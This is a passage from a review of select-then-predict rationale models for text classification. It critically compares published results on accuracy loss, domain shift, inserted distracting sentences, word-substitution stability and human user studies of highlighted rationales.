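|---|---|---|---|
| SST, two classes | 22.65 | 3.31 | 90.0 |
| SST, three classes | 7.09 | 0 | 17.82 |
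| SST, five classes | 9.85 | 2.97 | 13.45 |
| AGNews | 33.33 | 199.02 | 50.0 |
| IMDB | 22.23 | 12.63 | 14.66 |
| Evidence Inference | 36.59 | 85.19 | 9.76 |
| MultiRC | 31.43 | 75.0 | 0.0 |
| Movies | 160.0 | – | 20.0 |
| Beer | 37.93 | 13.64 | – |

Almost every entry is above zero, so the loss of accuracy is real. But Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the columns are not comparable, because they combined published figures with their own runs and the architectures differ. In the first row, for example, a comparison would be misleading. FRESH's 90 per cent comes from the BERT experiments of Jain and colleagues, in which the 2016 model's error was 160 per cent higher than the full-text model's, so the table's 22.65 for the 2016 model must come from another setup.

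Relative increases in error also look large when the full-text model makes few mistakes. FRESH's 20 per cent increase on Movies corresponds to a drop in F1 from 0.95 to 0.94.

Jacovi and Goldberg attribute the loss of accuracy to the selector summarizing the text imperfectly. They add that some tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, may not suit summaries at all.

### Reviews from other sources

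A model restricted to the relevant words might cope better with unfamiliar text, since it can leave out details specific to one source. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested this by training on one set of reviews and testing on others, without retraining. The table shows F1 for some of the twelve pairs. HardKuma used a recurrent network and FRESH used BERT with scaled attention, so each has its own full-text baseline.

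| Trained on | Tested on | Recurrent, full text | HardKuma | BERT, full text | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Yelp | 68.7 | 67.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 41.0 | 47.2 | 91.0 | 87.8 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 84.5 | 73.3 | 88.6 | 78.0 |
| Digital music | Pantry products | 55.3 | 54.7 | 64.6 | 59.1 |
| Pantry products | Musical instruments | 55.9 | 57.4 | 64.5 | 63.8 |

HardKuma's F1 did not differ significantly from its baseline's in nine of the twelve pairs. The same was true of FRESH in five pairs when it used scaled attention or DeepLift. Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that select-then-predict models can be used on new kinds of text without much loss.

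That reading is generous, because with five runs per model, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance. In the second row, HardKuma counts as comparable to its baseline, but both do about as well as random guessing on a two-class task. HardKuma also had a weaker baseline to match, and FRESH's absolute scores were higher in eleven of the twelve pairs. The results do suggest that restricting the input usually adds little to the performance lost when the data source changes, but they give no sign that it helps.

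An example suggests one reason for the losses. For the instrument review "Work great and sound good", a BERT classifier trained on instrument or music reviews gave more weight to "sound good", while one trained on reviews of pantry products, where nobody writes about sound, favored "Work great". FRESH uses such scores to choose which words its predictor sees, so the predictor could miss the more specific praise.

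### Distracting sentences

Leaving words out should help most when someone has added text that doesn't belong. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) inserted a sentence such as "The tea looks horrible" into positive beer reviews, and its opposite into negative ones. For the FEVER claims, they inserted a version of the claim altered to be about somebody else. None of these insertions changes the right answer. They compared an ordinary BERT model with two rationale models built on BERT: SPECTRA and the information bottleneck model of Paranjape and colleagues. The table shows scores before and after the insertion, measured by F1 for SQuAD, a set of questions on Wikipedia passages, and by accuracy for the other datasets.

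| Dataset | Full text | Information bottleneck | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Hotel | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues emphasize that the rationale models lose less under attack than the full-text model on four of the five datasets, but the rationale models also start lower on three of those four. Under attack, the full-text model is still the best of the three on SQuAD and nearly level with the others on MultiRC. Rationale models do clearly better only on beer, where the difference is almost 30 points, and on FEVER, where the information bottleneck model has the advantage.

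The result reverses on hotel reviews, where the task is to judge cleanliness. One of the inserted sentences was about a car. The information bottleneck model picked that sentence's adjective 98.5 per cent of the time when it was "dirty" or "clean", and 50 per cent of the time when it was "old" or "new". The equivalent model for beer picked "horrible" or "fabulous" from the sentence about tea only 20.5 per cent of the time. A selector that picks an adjective regardless of what it describes makes matters worse, because it passes the misleading word to a predictor that sees little other text.

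The effect of an inserted sentence also depends on its position. On SQuAD, adding one at the end of the passage reduced the information bottleneck model's F1 from 77.1 to 72.1, and adding one at the beginning reduced it to 40.9.

Training on human evidence annotations didn't protect the model against inserted sentences. On FEVER, when the sentence was inserted at the beginning, the model trained with annotations selected it in 88 per cent of cases, compared with 56 per cent for the model trained without them. The model trained with annotations was also better at finding the real evidence. A plausible explanation is that it had learned to select sentences that resemble the claim, as the inserted sentence does by design. Measuring agreement with human rationales on clean text would not have revealed this weakness.

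Chen and colleagues got better results by inserting random Wikipedia sentences into the training texts and penalizing the selector for picking them. The model without annotations then picked the misleading sentence in only 9 per cent of cases, and its accuracy under attack on FEVER rose from 82.6 to 87.0 per cent.

An attacker can also target the explanation instead of the prediction. In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) inserted phrases that changed the rationales of five models but left their predictions mostly unchanged. Using BERT or human annotations did not make the models less vulnerable to these attacks.

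### Small changes of wording

Rationales can change even when nobody is attacking the model. Zheng and colleagues replaced single nouns, verbs and adjectives in SST sentences with near-synonyms, such as changing "Escapism in its purest form" to "Escapism in its purest kind". They used BERT to propose words that fit the context and a synonym dictionary to filter them. Five graduate students checked 100 of the changed sentences and judged that 91 kept their sentiment. For all 91, they thought the original rationale would still support the prediction.

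Zheng and colleagues then tested HardKuma and a 2016 model trained on sampled masks, each of which picked about a quarter of the words. They counted only the replacements that left the predicted label unchanged.

| | HardKuma | 2016 model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, five classes (%) | 47.3 | 43.3 |
| Replacements that changed the rationale (%) | 33.5 | 22.6 |
| Replacements that changed two or more picks (%) | 8.0 | 1.2 |
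| Changed picks located at the replaced word (%) | 29.6 | 78.3 |

The last row matters most. When replacing a word changes the 2016 model's rationale, the word that enters or leaves is usually the replaced one, which is fairly easy to understand. In HardKuma, 70 per cent of the changed picks were other words, often five or more positions away. Most changes involved a single word, but a rationale covering a quarter of an average SST sentence has only about four words.

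Zheng and colleagues tested one trained model of each kind, so another seed might give different rates. They also counted any nonzero mask value as a pick, so a HardKuma word whose value goes from zero to a half counts as much as one whose value goes from zero to one. Somewhat reassuringly, adjectives, which carry much of the sentiment, were more stable than nouns and verbs. In the 2016 model, adjectives made up 30.6 per cent of the picked words but only 20.6 per cent of the changes.

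A selector can be unstable even when the predictor receives only the words it picks. If it picks different words from two sentences with the same meaning, the two rationales still accurately record what the predictor received. *Towards Transparent AI* describes consistency under small changes as a sign of faithfulness, but a selector that always picks the first three words would be perfectly consistent. Instability does make a rationale less useful for anticipating how the model will treat the next text. For example, two applicants who wrote nearly the same letter could get the same decision with different reasons.

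### What people can do with a rationale

Zheng and colleagues tested whether people can predict which words the selector will pick. They showed graduate students with knowledge of machine learning ten pairs of original and changed sentences with the picked words in bold. In each of 20 questions, the students then chose which of two sets of picks for a new pair was the real one. They were right in 45 of 80 cases, or 56 per cent, and one reported "lots of guessing". None of them seems to have found a rule that worked, but ten examples are not much to learn from. The sample is also too small to rule out a modest ability, since the result is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 45 to 67 per cent.

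The user study of FRESH had a more encouraging result. Jain and colleagues took 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC questions, and showed each extract to three people, who chose the label. The table gives the percentage of majority votes that were correct. With human-marked evidence, the majority vote was correct for 99 per cent of the reviews and 87 per cent of the MultiRC questions.

| Source of the extract | Reviews, one span | Reviews, separate words | MultiRC, one span | MultiRC, separate words |
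|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84 | 65 | 65 | 58 |
| 2016 model | 88 | 84 | 57 | 66 |
| FRESH | 92 | 87 | 69 | 65 |

The 92 per cent for FRESH is only eight points above the 84 per cent for a random span, because almost any 200 consecutive words of a film review reveal whether the reviewer liked the film. With 100 reviews, the four points between FRESH and the 2016 model could easily be chance. Selections of separate words are a better test of the selector, and on these both models beat random words by around 20 points. On MultiRC, people answered less accurately with the 2016 model's spans than with random ones, although the model's spans were slightly easier to read and people were about equally confident with both.

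The two studies measure different things, so they do not conflict. Jain and colleagues put a person in the predictor's place and compared the answers with the true labels. A high score means the extract contains evidence for the right answer. Participants did not have to know what FRESH's predictor had output or why the selector had chosen that passage. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, the task was to guess the selector's choice, and the true label was irrelevant. A selector that picks good evidence unpredictably can pass the first test and fail the second.

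Neither study measured simulatability, which is whether a rationale helps people predict the model's output. Chan and colleagues measured it in the study where A2R's rationales misled people about its output, and *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) measured it using film reviews and rationales of different lengths. People shown rationales containing 10 per cent of the text guessed the model's label with an accuracy of 0.61, compared with 0.63 for random words. Their understanding levelled off only at around 40 per cent of the text. Many of the models in this field select 10 or 20 per cent, which may work better for the predictor than for people reading the rationale.

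Such studies are expensive, and researchers have begun to replace the participants with language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can answer without using the explanation. A model that can classify the review by itself will often guess the label correctly whatever the rationale contains.

Recent work with human participants has mostly shifted to explanations written by language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people predicted a model's answer to a follow-up question before and after reading its written explanation. The explanation could help when it stated a criterion that the model also applied, and could distract when it was persuasive but irrelevant to the follow-up. A rationale made of selected words cannot state a criterion, so the reader has to infer one.

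Highlights may be more useful for checking an answer than for understanding a model. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* acknowledges that extractive methods have gone out of fashion because they express so little, but argues that they suit some basic questions about how a document supports a prediction. In *HoT* (2025), a language model tagged the facts in its reasoning that came from the question, and people who saw these facts highlighted judged the answers about 15 seconds faster. However, the model was not a select-then-predict model, and faster checking helps only if people still catch the wrong answers.

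When asked their opinion, people tend to want more than highlights. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for fake-review detection, most participants judged highlighted words negatively, although a few valued them for quick reading. One participant wanted a short note beside the highlights on why they were relevant, and several suggested combining highlights with a written explanation.
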